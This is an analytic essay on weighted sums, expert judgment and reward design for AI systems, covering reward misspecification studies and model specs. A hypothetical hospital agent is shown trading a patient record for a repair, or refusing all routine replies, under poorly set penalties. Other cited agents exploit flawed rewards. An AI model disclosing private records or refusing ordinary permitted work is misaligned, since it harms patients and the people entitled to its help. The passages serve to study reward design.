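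The statistician Samuel Wilks published the general result in 1938. Given enough cues that all correlate positively with one another, almost any set of positive weights produces nearly the same ranking. Suppose one committee counts half of the cues double and another counts the other half double. If every pair of cues correlates .3, the committees' totals correlate .89 with two cues, .96 with ten, and .98 with twenty. But if the cues are unrelated, the totals correlate .80 no matter how many there are. Overlap among the cues brings the totals closer together because when one cue partly repeats another, it matters less which of them gets more weight.

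Yu and Kuncel cite Waller's later version of the same idea. With three or more cues, infinitely many sets of weights have validity only slightly below the best. A regression's exact weights are therefore poor evidence about which cues matter, even when the regression predicts well.

In 1975, Einhorn and Hogarth derived the lowest possible correlation between a sum with equal weights and one with regression weights. This minimum rises as the cues overlap more but falls as their number grows. It occurs when one cue has all the regression weight, whereas Wilks's finding that agreement increases with the number of cues applies when the weight is spread over many cues. Equal weighting is therefore a poor choice when one cue dominates and the others add little. For example, if the cues correlate .3 with each other and only one has any weight in the best sum, the equally weighted sum correlates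 .81 with the best sum when there are two cues, but only .61 when there are ten.

People also do worse when some cues matter much more than others. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, judges had an average validity of .66 when the true weights were equal, and .51 when each cue outweighed all the less important ones combined.

Wainer tried to calculate how much is lost by using equal weights. His theorem assumes that the cues are unrelated and standardized, that each true weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between .25 and .75, and that the forecaster uses .5 for all of them. He calculated that with k cues, equal weights would reduce the share of variation explained by less than k/96 on average. The figure should be k/48, because his calculation leaves out a factor of two when it averages over the interval. His assumptions also allow for only about three cues, because the squared weights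 of unrelated cues add up to the share of variation explained, and four weights around .5 would already explain all of it.

With the corrected figure, three cues explain about 81% of the variation when given their true weights and about 75% when weighted equally, so equal weights achieve about 96% of the best possible validity. Wainer's arithmetic was wrong, but his conclusion still holds for weights that all have the same sign and do not differ by much more than a factor of three.

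Wainer went further and concluded that anyone interested only in prediction would very rarely need unequal weights, even with unlimited data. Einhorn and Hogarth disagreed, and did not recommend equal weights when a sample is large enough to show that the true weights differ. Dawes's tasks support both views. G for equal weights, which is their validity divided by that of the best-fitting regression, is .87 for the Illinois grades, .89 for the faculty ratings and 1.00 for the ellipses, but only .74 for the psychiatric patients.

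The psychiatric task was difficult, but it did not require precise weights. In earlier work with these profiles, Goldberg had developed a diagnostic formula that adds three of the 11 scores, subtracts two others and ignores the remaining six. It has no weights apart from the plus and minus signs, yet its validity was .44, compared with .46 for the full regression. The .44 may be slightly too high, since Goldberg had worked with the same profiles before. But the formula came so close to the regression because someone had chosen the right five scores and the right signs, after which precise weights could add almost nothing.

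### Noise in fitted weights

In practice, researchers have to estimate the best weights from past cases, so the estimates depend on which cases happened to be in the sample. They can reflect chance patterns in the sample, which cross-validation exposes, and Wainer points out that a few extreme cases can also pull them far from the best values. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from data.

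Suppose four unrelated cues have true weights of .1, .2, .3 and .4. The best weighted sum explains 30% of the variation, the total of the squared weights, and has a validity of .55. Equal weights of .25 are off by .15, .05, .05 and .15. The squares of those errors add up to .05, so equal weights explain 5 percentage points less, or 25%, and have a validity of .50. Statisticians call this kind of error bias, and more data would not reduce it.

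Fitted weights are right on average, but any one set of them is off by chance, and variance measures the size of that error. For unrelated cues, the variance of each fitted weight is roughly the unexplained share of the outcome divided by the number of cases, here .70/n. With four weights, the expected loss is about 2.8/n. With 20 past cases, that is 14 percentage points, nearly three times the loss from equal weights. The two losses are the same with 56 cases, and with 400 the fitted weights lose less than one point.

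The two methods therefore break even at about 14 cases per cue in this example. Dawes's rule of thumb, based on several computer simulations, is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights. But the ratio depends on the problem, as Dawes acknowledges. If the true weights in the example were only half as far apart, equal weights would lose a quarter as much, and fitted weights would need about 236 cases, or 59 per cue, to break even. The break-even point is also higher when the outcome is less predictable, because there is more noise to fit.

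Dawes's data fit this rule on the psychiatric and grade tasks, but not on the faculty ratings. Regression did better on the psychiatric task, which had many patients per cue, and equal weights did slightly better on the grade tasks, which had few students per cue. For the faculty ratings, Dawes estimated the weights on half of the 111 students. That is about 18 per cue, which should have been just enough for regression, yet equal weights still did clearly better on new cases. Part of that difference is probably luck, because the samples were so small.

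Models of judges need fewer cases than models of outcomes. The clinicians' verdicts were much easier to predict from the test scores than the diagnoses were, with an Rₛ of .77 compared with an Rₑ of .46. The scores leave about 41% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained, compared with 79% for the diagnoses, so a model of the verdicts is fitted to roughly half as much noise. When Goldberg fitted the models of the clinicians to only 86 profiles and tested them on the other 775, they still did better than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons. In the sample of 200 patients where the clinicians had been most accurate, he used only 33 profiles, three for each score, and the models still did better 62% of the time.

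The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and asked whether a rule can do better by ignoring most of the cues. His best-known example, take-the-best, compares two options on the most predictive cue and chooses the one that scores higher. If they tie, it moves to the next cue. Gigerenzer, Daniel Goldstein and others tested the rule on 20 datasets, as Hogarth and Karelaia (2004) report in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*. On new cases, take-the-best picked the right option 71% of the time, equal weights 69% and regression 68%. Gigerenzer explains this by the trade-off between bias and variance. A rule that ignores cues is sure to be wrong about some of them, but it has less to estimate, so it changes less from one sample to the next.

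The margins are narrow, and the cues in that comparison could take only two values, such as yes or no. When the cues were exact numbers, regression and take-the-best both reached 76%, so the simple rule no longer had an advantage.

Hogarth and Karelaia worked out when regression, equal weights and a single cue should each do best. Regression does better than equal weights when the cues differ in validity and there are many cases per cue. A single cue does better than equal weights when it is much more valid than the others or when the cues overlap heavily. Heavy overlap makes the weights unimportant, but it also makes extra cues less useful. Suppose three cues have validities of .5, .4 and .3. If they correlate .1 with each other, their equally weighted sum has a validity of .63, so adding the two weaker cues helps a lot. If they correlate .5, the sum has a validity of .49, slightly worse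 than the best cue alone.

### The conditions for using crude weights

These arguments assume that someone has already chosen good cues. Equal weighting counts a bad cue as much as a good one. If five useful cues are unrelated to each other and equally valid, adding five irrelevant ones lowers the validity of the sum by about 29%, because half of what the formula adds up is now noise. A regression with plenty of data would give the irrelevant cues weights near zero.

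Knowing the direction of each cue matters more than weighting it precisely. With the same five useful cues, counting one of them double reduces the sum's validity by about 5%, while giving one the wrong sign reduces it by 40%. Wainer recommends dropping any cue whose direction is in doubt. He also recommends checking that the cues correlate positively once they all point the right way, because the flat maximum does not hold when cues have strong negative correlations. At r = −.5, the two committees' totals would correlate only .50.

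Finally, a higher value on a cue has to predict a better outcome whatever the values of the other cues. Dawes calls such a cue conditionally monotone, and the relationship does not have to be a straight line. In the ellipse task, simple addition worked almost perfectly even though the true values were calculated by multiplying cues, because a higher value on any cue always raised the true value.

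Some cues, such as body temperature or the length of a chatbot's answer, can be either too high or too low. Neither a positive nor a negative weight is right for such a cue until someone recodes it, for instance as the distance from a normal temperature or a suitable length. And if a cue is good in some cases and bad in others, depending on the other cues, a weighted sum will get some of those cases wrong whatever the weights are.

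## The case for learning a reward instead of writing one

Crude weights work well when someone knows which cues matter and whether each one counts for or against. Researchers who favor learned rewards agree that people can often supply that much, but doubt that people can say how much of one good thing to give up for another. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A good driver keeps a safe distance, holds a reasonable speed, stays well away from pedestrians and doesn't change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down the weights that define driving well. They pointed out that people teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating, not by explaining a reward function.

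The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) requires even less from people, who only have to recognize good behavior. They can do this even for a robot with many joints and an inhuman body, whose movements would be hard to demonstrate.

This position can be reconciled with the flat maximum, which implies that it hardly matters who sets the weights. The flat maximum doesn't hold when the things being weighted conflict, and a reward function often has to balance conflicting goals, such as speed and safety. If X and Y correlated −.9, the totals of the two committees that ranked applicants by X + 2Y and 2X + Y would correlate −.36, so applicants ranked high by one committee would tend to be ranked low by the other.

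### Weights that experts have written

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. For nine of the reward functions, they could work out the total reward for three simple trips: reaching the destination, crashing halfway there, and staying parked. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to crashing halfway than to staying parked.

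The other two had the order right but the amounts wrong. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometer and loses 100 points for a crash. Crashing halfway through a 10-kilometer trip totals −95, much worse than the 0 for staying parked. But a car that crashes once every 150 kilometers earns 150 points for every 100 it loses, so it still scores higher than a parked car. Driving and parking tie when the number of kilometers per crash equals the penalty in points. A designer who would accept at most one crash in 100,000 kilometers therefore needs a penalty of 100,000 points, which few people would guess.

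Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for all nine functions and compared it with American crash rates. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still get as much reward as a parked car. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

Designers have a practical reason to set such low penalties, because a car that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the cues by hand until the car learned to drive acceptably. The weights therefore partly reflect what helped an untrained car learn. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty for a crash in advance, starting training with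 a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning write rewards for a much simpler task. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They were training an agent, a simulated creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of 200 time steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants set just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

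Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted reward values for which the highest-scoring strategy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best (+1), being hungry and thirsty was worst (−1), and being hungry but not thirsty (+0.3) was better than being fed but thirsty (−0.35). This is a sensible ranking of situations, but the highest-scoring strategy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps and avoids being hungry and thirsty far from the water, which would score −1 a step. Most participants (83%) scored how good each situation was in this way, and only 30% remarked on how the scores would add up over time.

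Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards: they abandoned a reward function that worked much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. This is a loose test, since it ignores the algorithm settings the participant had chosen and requires an earlier attempt to do better with only one of the three algorithms. In a larger computer experiment that supports the general point, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did the task, then changed how heavily the algorithm discounted later rewards and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of only .07.

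These results show that people write rewards badly, but not that learning a reward would have worked better. In the grid task, a simpler formula would have worked better. A reward of 1 for every step on which the agent was fed, and 0 otherwise, matches the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 of the participants' valid reward functions, this one ranked first with two of the four algorithms they tested. Yet nearly all the participants added rewards for intermediate steps such as drinking.

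### Learning the weights but keeping the cues

Abbeel and Ng's method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backward from behavior to a reward that would explain it. They assumed that the expert was trying to maximize a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right lane or colliding with a car. With a reward of that form, a driver's total depends only on how much of each feature the driver accumulates:

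total reward = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

Here μ₁ is the expected amount of the first feature over a whole drive, with later moments counting slightly less. If a learner accumulates the same amount of each feature as the expert, it earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are, so the algorithm tries to match those amounts.

1. Record the expert driving and add up the amount of each feature. Start the learner with any behavior and do the same.
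2. Find the weights that put the expert ahead of every behavior tried so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, train the learner to maximize the reward with those weights, add up its new amounts, and return to step 2.

Suppose the expert spends 70% of the time in the right lane and 30% on the shoulder, while the learner's first attempt spends 20% and 50%. The first reward weights are proportional to the differences, 0.5 for the right lane and -0.2 for the shoulder. Training on them will probably overshoot the expert's percentages, and the next round corrects for that. At the end, a person can pick the best of the behaviors found, or the learner can choose one at random before each drive, with probabilities set so that its average time in each place matches the expert's.

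Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They then tried it in a driving simulator with 15 features. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated all five, including the bad driving. When the demonstrator tried to hit other cars, the algorithm's car spent 13% of its time in collisions, compared with 12% for the demonstrator's.

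The guarantee covers the behavior but not the weights. With a careful demonstrator, the learned weights were −0.077 for a collision, +0.032 for the right lane and +0.008 for the middle lane. If we ignore the features for distance to other cars, a third of a second in the right lane instead of the middle would make up for a tenth of a second of collision. The learned driver almost never collided, but its weights would be a poor measure of how bad a crash is if reused on another road.

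*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) studies weights that already affect what millions of people see. Many social media platforms rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted behaviors, such as the chance that a user will click, like or comment. Employees usually set the weights using experiments on users, surveys and their own judgment. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. The company's own research later found that the heavy weight on the angry reaction had led to more misinformation and toxic content.

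In Milli and colleagues' model, the best weight for a behavior depends on how much more often users do it with content they value on reflection than with content they don't. It also depends on the variance of the platform's prediction of that behavior, which tends to be high when past data are scarce. If we set aside publishers' attempts to game the ranking, the best weight is proportional to this gap in frequency divided by the variance. Suppose the gap is 0.2 for likes, with a variance of 0.04, and 0.1 for clicks, with a variance of 0.01. The ratios are 5 and 10, so clicks should get twice the weight of likes even though likes better distinguish the content users value.

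Milli and colleagues applied the model to about 70 million links shared on Facebook. Their weights delivered more value to users than weights that ignored the variance, and also reduced misinformation, which the model had not targeted. They did not conclude that platforms should learn the whole ranking rule from data, noting that designers can read and adjust simple weights, and that people may be better than existing automated methods at anticipating how publishers will respond.

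### Learning from comparisons

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from people's comparisons, but typically on small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues gave a neural network the robot's raw observations or the game's screen images, and it learned its own features. Three processes ran at the same time. The system practiced the task to earn the reward that the network currently predicted. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of that practice and chose the better clip in each pair, usually within five seconds. The network then adjusted its predictions to fit the choices so far. Christiano and colleagues trained several such networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

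They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, comparing it with ordinary training on each task's built-in reward. They ran it both with human choices and with artificial ones that always followed the built-in reward.

| Task | Result of training on a learned reward |
|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | Nearly matched the built-in reward with 700 comparisons, and slightly beat it with 1,400 artificial ones |
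| Ant, a four-legged robot | Human choices did clearly better than artificial ones |
| Enduro, a driving game | Human choices beat the built-in reward |
| Pong and BeamRider | Artificial choices matched the built-in reward or came close |
| Qbert | Artificial choices came close eventually, but with human choices the system never passed the first level |
| Breakout and Space Invaders | Artificial choices led to progress but never matched the built-in reward |

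The two successes with human choices have similar explanations. In Enduro, a system that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely earns points to learn from. The raters favored clips in which it was getting closer to overtaking. For the Ant, raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The built-in reward also had a bonus for standing upright, but the raters' choices were more useful. Each result with human choices comes from a single run, so luck may have played a part.

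Christiano and colleagues scored every run by the built-in reward, so a learned reward that beat it was a better training signal for the same goal, but not necessarily a better definition of that goal. Their stronger argument comes from tasks with no built-in reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips repeatedly and land upright each time.

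The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless rallies.

Developers soon applied the same method to chatbots. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025) describes reward learning as still the standard way to align language models.

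### Rewards written by language models

For robots and games, recent research has mostly tested a third option, in which a language model writes the reward function as code. *RF-Agent* (2026) motivates this approach by noting that expert-written rewards are readable but take skill to write and may be far from the best possible, while learned rewards need a lot of expert data and are hard to interpret.

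Eureka, an early system of this kind, has a language model write several reward functions, trains an agent on each, and gives the model a summary of the results so that it can write better functions. According to the *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025), Eureka's rewards beat human-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks. A similar system, Text2Reward, matched or beat human-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. In *Text2Touch* (2025), where a robot hand turns objects using touch, the model-written rewards consistently beat the human-written one in simulation and used only about a tenth as many variables.

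These systems automate the trial and error that Booth and colleagues criticized, and part of their advantage may come from running more trials. Each experiment in Text2Touch produced 20 reward functions, while Booth's participants each tried about four in their hour. The resulting rewards still have the form of a hand-designed reward, with named cues and explicit weights, so the systems' advantage is evidence against human authors more than against written formulas.

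People remained useful as judges of the results. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) compared agents trained on model-written rewards with GT Sophy, an expert-level racing agent. With human feedback between rounds, all ten runs produced an agent that met the limits on collisions and time spent off the track, and three beat Sophy. Without human feedback, only three runs met the limits and one beat Sophy.

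### A reward model is a model of its raters

A reward model trained on people's comparisons can do better than its raters for the same reason that Goldberg's linear models of clinicians did better than the clinicians. Each model leaves out the inconsistency in the judgments it was trained on.

Suppose that in 80% of pairs each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the better answer. In the other 20%, the worse answer sounds more confident, and each rater has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. Overall, the raters are right 64% of the time. A reward model that learns the majority choice for each kind of pair is right 80% of the time. But it is wrong on every pair where the worse answer sounds more confident, while an individual rater gets 40% of those pairs right. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct these errors and would make the model more certain of them.

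In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, agents trained on human choices often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer artificial ones, so extra comparisons could make up for the raters' random errors. Qbert may have had a different problem. Christiano and colleagues suspect that its short clips confused the raters, and more choices from confused raters would not necessarily help.

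When a reward model disagrees with its raters, it is therefore hard to tell which is right. Revel and colleagues compared the human choices with GPT-4 Turbo's labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training on their choices, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. Some of the human choices in that second group were probably mistakes. But two language models can also share a bias that people lack, so their agreement doesn't show who was right.

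A modeler who misjudges how people compare clips can add an error that the raters never made. Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge clips by the quality of the decisions in them, unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward with the same best behavior as the true one. Under the usual assumption, that people judge by total reward, there is no such guarantee in several situations, including when each clip shows only one step.

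A model with a lot of prior knowledge might outperform its supervisors by more than the older linear models did. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 became more accurate than its supervisor, typically closing about half the gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. It apparently used the weak labels to identify the task, then relied on its prior knowledge to do it. But it closed only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. Reward models have to do this task, so the gains from the other tasks may not carry over. The supervisors were also small models, and a strong model may more easily avoid copying their mistakes than those of human raters.

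### Same cues or new ones

Dawes's comparisons held the cues fixed, but much of the evidence for learned rewards changes them too.

| Comparison | Cues | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's models of clinicians | Same for both | Judges' verdicts against weights fitted to them |
| Abbeel and Ng | Fixed by the designers | Whether learned weights reproduce an expert's driving |
| Booth and colleagues | Fixed by the experimenters | Whether people's weights express the goal |
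| Milli and colleagues | Same for both | Weights that account for noise against weights that don't |
| Christiano and colleagues | Learned by the network | A learned reward against a built-in one |
| *Text2Touch* | Chosen by a language model | A model-written reward against a human-written one |

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added hand-chosen cues to learned rewards. They trained ten language models as reward models on a public set of human choices between chatbot answers, then added four measurements of each answer: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how closely it matched the question. They evaluated each model by the chance that it scored a randomly picked preferred answer above a randomly picked rejected one. Adding the cues improved every model and raised the best result from below .74 to .84. The cues all came from text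 the networks had already read, so the networks had failed to extract some useful information that people could name.

None of these studies trained the same system on the same cues with hand-set weights, equal weights and weights learned from comparisons, which would be the closest equivalent of Dawes's test. The case for learning is therefore strongest where people cannot list the cues. A person who wants a robot to do a backflip can easily tell a good one from a bad one, but may have no idea which joint angles and speeds to weight.

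## The case for expert judgment and written rules

In the studies where formulas beat experts, people had already chosen what to record, including the 11 test scores for each patient and the seven ratings for each manager. The studies compared only how well formulas and experts used that information. Defenders of expert judgment think this comparison leaves out most of an expert's work. They also think some acts should stay off limits whatever the benefit, and a weighted sum handles such prohibitions badly.

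### What the comparisons left out

The psychologist Robert Holt made the first of these objections in 1958, four years after Meehl's book. To predict how people will do in a job, someone has to find out what the job demands, decide which qualities matter, choose ways to measure them and collect the data before combining the data into a prediction. Holt complained that many comparisons tested only that last step, often with clinicians who had never studied the outcome they were predicting. He called this naive clinical prediction. He thought formulas should be compared with sophisticated clinical prediction, in which clinicians study the outcome, choose and try out their measures, and then judge new cases.

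Holt returned to the subject in 1970. According to Dawes, he criticized details of several studies and suggested that clinicians' work may have more to do with understanding people than with predicting what will happen to them. Dawes replied that the two are different, but that few people would call something understanding if it gave no ability to predict. That reply is fair but doesn't settle the matter, because a therapist mostly needs to know what will happen if the treatment changes, and records of past outcomes often can't show that.

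Dawes, too, thought that choosing and coding the cues takes an expert, and he compared experts to chess players. A grand master sees the board in a way that brings the right moves to mind, without considering more moves than a weaker expert.

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease offers evidence for both sides. The doctors saw useful information in the biopsies but lost it when they rated overall severity. In some cases, higher severity ratings even correlated with longer survival. But the regression that did predict survival depended on doctors to examine the tissue and recognize what was there. The study supports having experts make the measurements and a formula combine them, which is also what Dawes recommended.

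A weighted sum can rank options, but in some work the expert has to think of them first. In the 1980s Gary Klein and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies and expected to find them comparing two plans at a time. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, which Klein later wrote with Daniel Kahneman, a much stronger skeptic of intuition, reports that the commanders usually thought of only one plan. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix it.

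Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

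The nurses' cues could go into a formula once they were written down, and the researchers did use them to train new nurses. But the formula could work only after someone had taken the nurses' intuition seriously. A modeler who had relied on the published literature would have missed some of the cues, and one who had relied on adult medicine would have given others the wrong sign, which does far more damage than a poor weight.

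### Where doctors keep up with the models

Experts do not always do worse than models, even when the task is pure prediction. The systematic review *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* covers 41 studies that compared clinicians' predictions of patient outcomes with those of statistical models. The median area under the curve was .73 for the models and .71 for the clinicians. This measure is the chance that a patient who later has the outcome, such as a complication, got a higher risk estimate than a patient who doesn't, and guessing would give .5.

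The evidence is poor, since 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias. The medians also combine different studies, so they don't show how often clinicians beat a model on the same patients. The area under the curve measures only how well patients are ranked by risk. A doctor who overstates every patient's risk by half would score as well as one who gets the risks exactly right, but would give worse advice about whether to operate.

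A smaller review of emergency departments found that clinicians and risk scores were about equally good at predicting deaths. Clinicians were better at predicting who would need intensive care, but only two studies had tested this. Doctors also decide who goes to intensive care, so the clinicians had the advantage of partly predicting their own or their colleagues' decisions.

*Are Prognostic Scores Better Than Clinician Judgment?* (2022) compared three scores with clinicians' own predictions of survival for patients in palliative care units who had weeks to live. The clinicians and one of the scores, PaP, did significantly better than the other two scores. PaP is the only one of the three that includes the clinician's prediction, which can supply nearly half of its points.

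Advocates of formulas can accept all of these results. If the two methods tie, the formula is the better choice because it is cheaper and more consistent, and PaP uses expert judgment as a cue, as Dawes would have wanted. But the ties show that the large gaps found in hiring and admissions do not carry over to every profession.

### Where experience teaches good intuition

Kahneman and Klein tried to explain why some professionals have good intuition and others don't. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

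A nurse in infant intensive care meets both conditions, because infants show early signs of infection and the nurse sees many sick infants. Stock traders and long-range political forecasters don't meet both. A stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Philip Tetlock followed experts' political forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

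People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback wicked. Dawes gave a milder example of a waiter who expects a bad tip from certain customers, pays them less attention and gets the bad tip.

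In 1992 James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and people who select job candidates did badly. This may be the best evidence that the comparisons with formulas were biased against experts, because Meehl, Dawes, and Kuncel and colleagues drew heavily on the professions in the second group. Their results are sound for those professions but are weaker evidence about professions in the first group, such as livestock judging.

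Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise: a person can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. The auditor's confidence won't show which tasks they do well, because confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he knew each one. He kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity.

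Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that an expert will beat a formula. Researchers who admire expert intuition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, and Kahneman and Klein point out that a clinician can be better than any novice and still be worse than a linear model. They think algorithms clearly outperform people in two settings. When cues are weak, people have trouble finding them and using them consistently. When the environment is almost perfectly predictable, as with automatic trains in airports, people make mistakes because their attention lapses.

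But formulas also depend on certain conditions, which Kahneman and Klein list as confidence in the choice of cues, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and circumstances that are unlikely to change. Chatbot developers often can't measure the outcome reliably, though they don't need to if they weight the cues equally.

### Do reward writers and raters have the right kind of experience?

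Kahneman and Klein's conditions are easy to apply to people who write reward functions or rate AI outputs, though they did not study either group. People who write rewards for a simulator have a regular environment and fairly quick feedback, but many of them lack practice. The participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four reward functions each, and a nurse would not have much intuition after seeing four infants. The feedback is also incomplete. A designer soon learns whether a simulated car drives well, but can't learn from the simulator how many crashes the public would accept in return for faster trips.

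How well raters can judge depends on what they are rating. The people who taught a simulated robot to do backflips had spent their lives watching bodies move and fall, and they could see in the clip whether the robot landed upright. A programmer who runs two pieces of code can find out immediately which one works. But someone who compares two answers about whether a pair of drugs is safe to take together may never learn which answer was right. If the employer checks that person's choices against those of other raters, the person learns to agree with the other raters, even when they are wrong.

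Rating could even be a wicked environment. Developers train the model on the raters' choices, so its later answers come closer to what the raters like. A rater who prefers confident answers will then see more of them, and may conclude that the model is improving and that their earlier choices were good. The rater's own taste would have partly produced this feedback, much as the physician's hands caused the illnesses he predicted.

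This weakens the case for relying on raters' overall impressions, but it doesn't favor formulas in every case. Someone who can't tell whether an answer about drugs is correct can't reliably score its accuracy on a checklist either. A pharmacist would help more there than a better way of combining the ratings.

### Why a veto is hard to write as a weight

In a weighted sum, a high score on one cue can make up for a low score on another. Dawes thought most judges would agree that this is right for test scores and grades. A weighted sum is the wrong way to judge acts that people want to rule out completely, because high scores on other cues could offset them.

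Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to answer patients' requests. The agent earns 1 point for each request it completes and loses a fixed penalty whenever it discloses a medical record to someone with no right to see it. The hospital never wants the agent to knowingly make such a disclosure. A contractor offers to fix a software fault in exchange for one patient's record, and the repair would let the agent complete 10,000 more requests. The agent scores higher by accepting if the penalty is less than 10,000 points.

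If the hospital set the penalty at 20,000, the agent could score higher by never answering email, because ordinary replies also carry a little risk. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disclosing a record to the wrong person. The agent would gain 1 point per reply but lose an average of 20 to the penalty. Sending replies would raise its score only if the penalty were below 1,000.

| Penalty for a disclosure | Trading a record for the repair | Sending a routine reply |
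|---|---|---|
| 100 | +9,900, so the agent does it | +0.9, so the agent does it |
| 5,000 | +5,000, so the agent does it | −4, so the agent refuses |
| 20,000 | −10,000, so the agent refuses | −19, so the agent refuses |
| 100, plus a rule against knowing disclosure | Forbidden | +0.9, so the agent does it |

No single penalty gives the right answer in both cases, and the middle one gives the wrong answer in both. A written rule solves the problem by forbidding the trade and leaving the small risk of a misdirected email to the ordinary penalty. Designers of rewards for self-driving cars face a similar conflict over the penalty for a crash.

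With unit weights, the penalty would shrink as the disclosures became more common. If they occur in 1 case in 10,000, a case with a disclosure is 100 standard deviations away from a case without one, which would outweigh almost anything else. If they occur in 1 case in 5, the difference is only 2.5 standard deviations, and good scores on a few other cues could make up for it.

Someone who favors weighted sums can reasonably reply that the hospital example uses one cue where it needs two. If knowing and accidental disclosures are separate cues, the hospital can penalize the first by 20,000 and the second by 100, and the sum will get both cases right. This works as long as the hospital knows the largest gain a disclosure could bring. If the repair were worth 30,000 requests, the agent would knowingly make the disclosure to get it. A weight can therefore act as a veto, but only if the cue is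 carefully defined and the weight is larger than a known limit on everything else in the sum.

A veto is also a form of mechanical combination, because a program can apply it as a fixed rule before adding up the other cues. The example is an argument against adding everything together, but it doesn't show that a person should judge each case as a whole. Somebody still has to decide what counts as "knowingly." An agent that is 60% sure a caller is lying needs either a numerical threshold or judgment. A strict rule will also give the wrong answer in the occasional case where disclosing a record would save someone's life.

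### Rules that people can debate and check

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that AI developers around the world have begun to publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, usually called model specs, but that little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) describes an early structure of OpenAI's Model Spec, which dates from May 2024, with broad objectives, hard rules, and defaults that developers and users could override. The hard rules work as vetoes, since no amount of helpfulness can make up for breaking one. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example that OpenAI's models should never generate sexual content involving minors.

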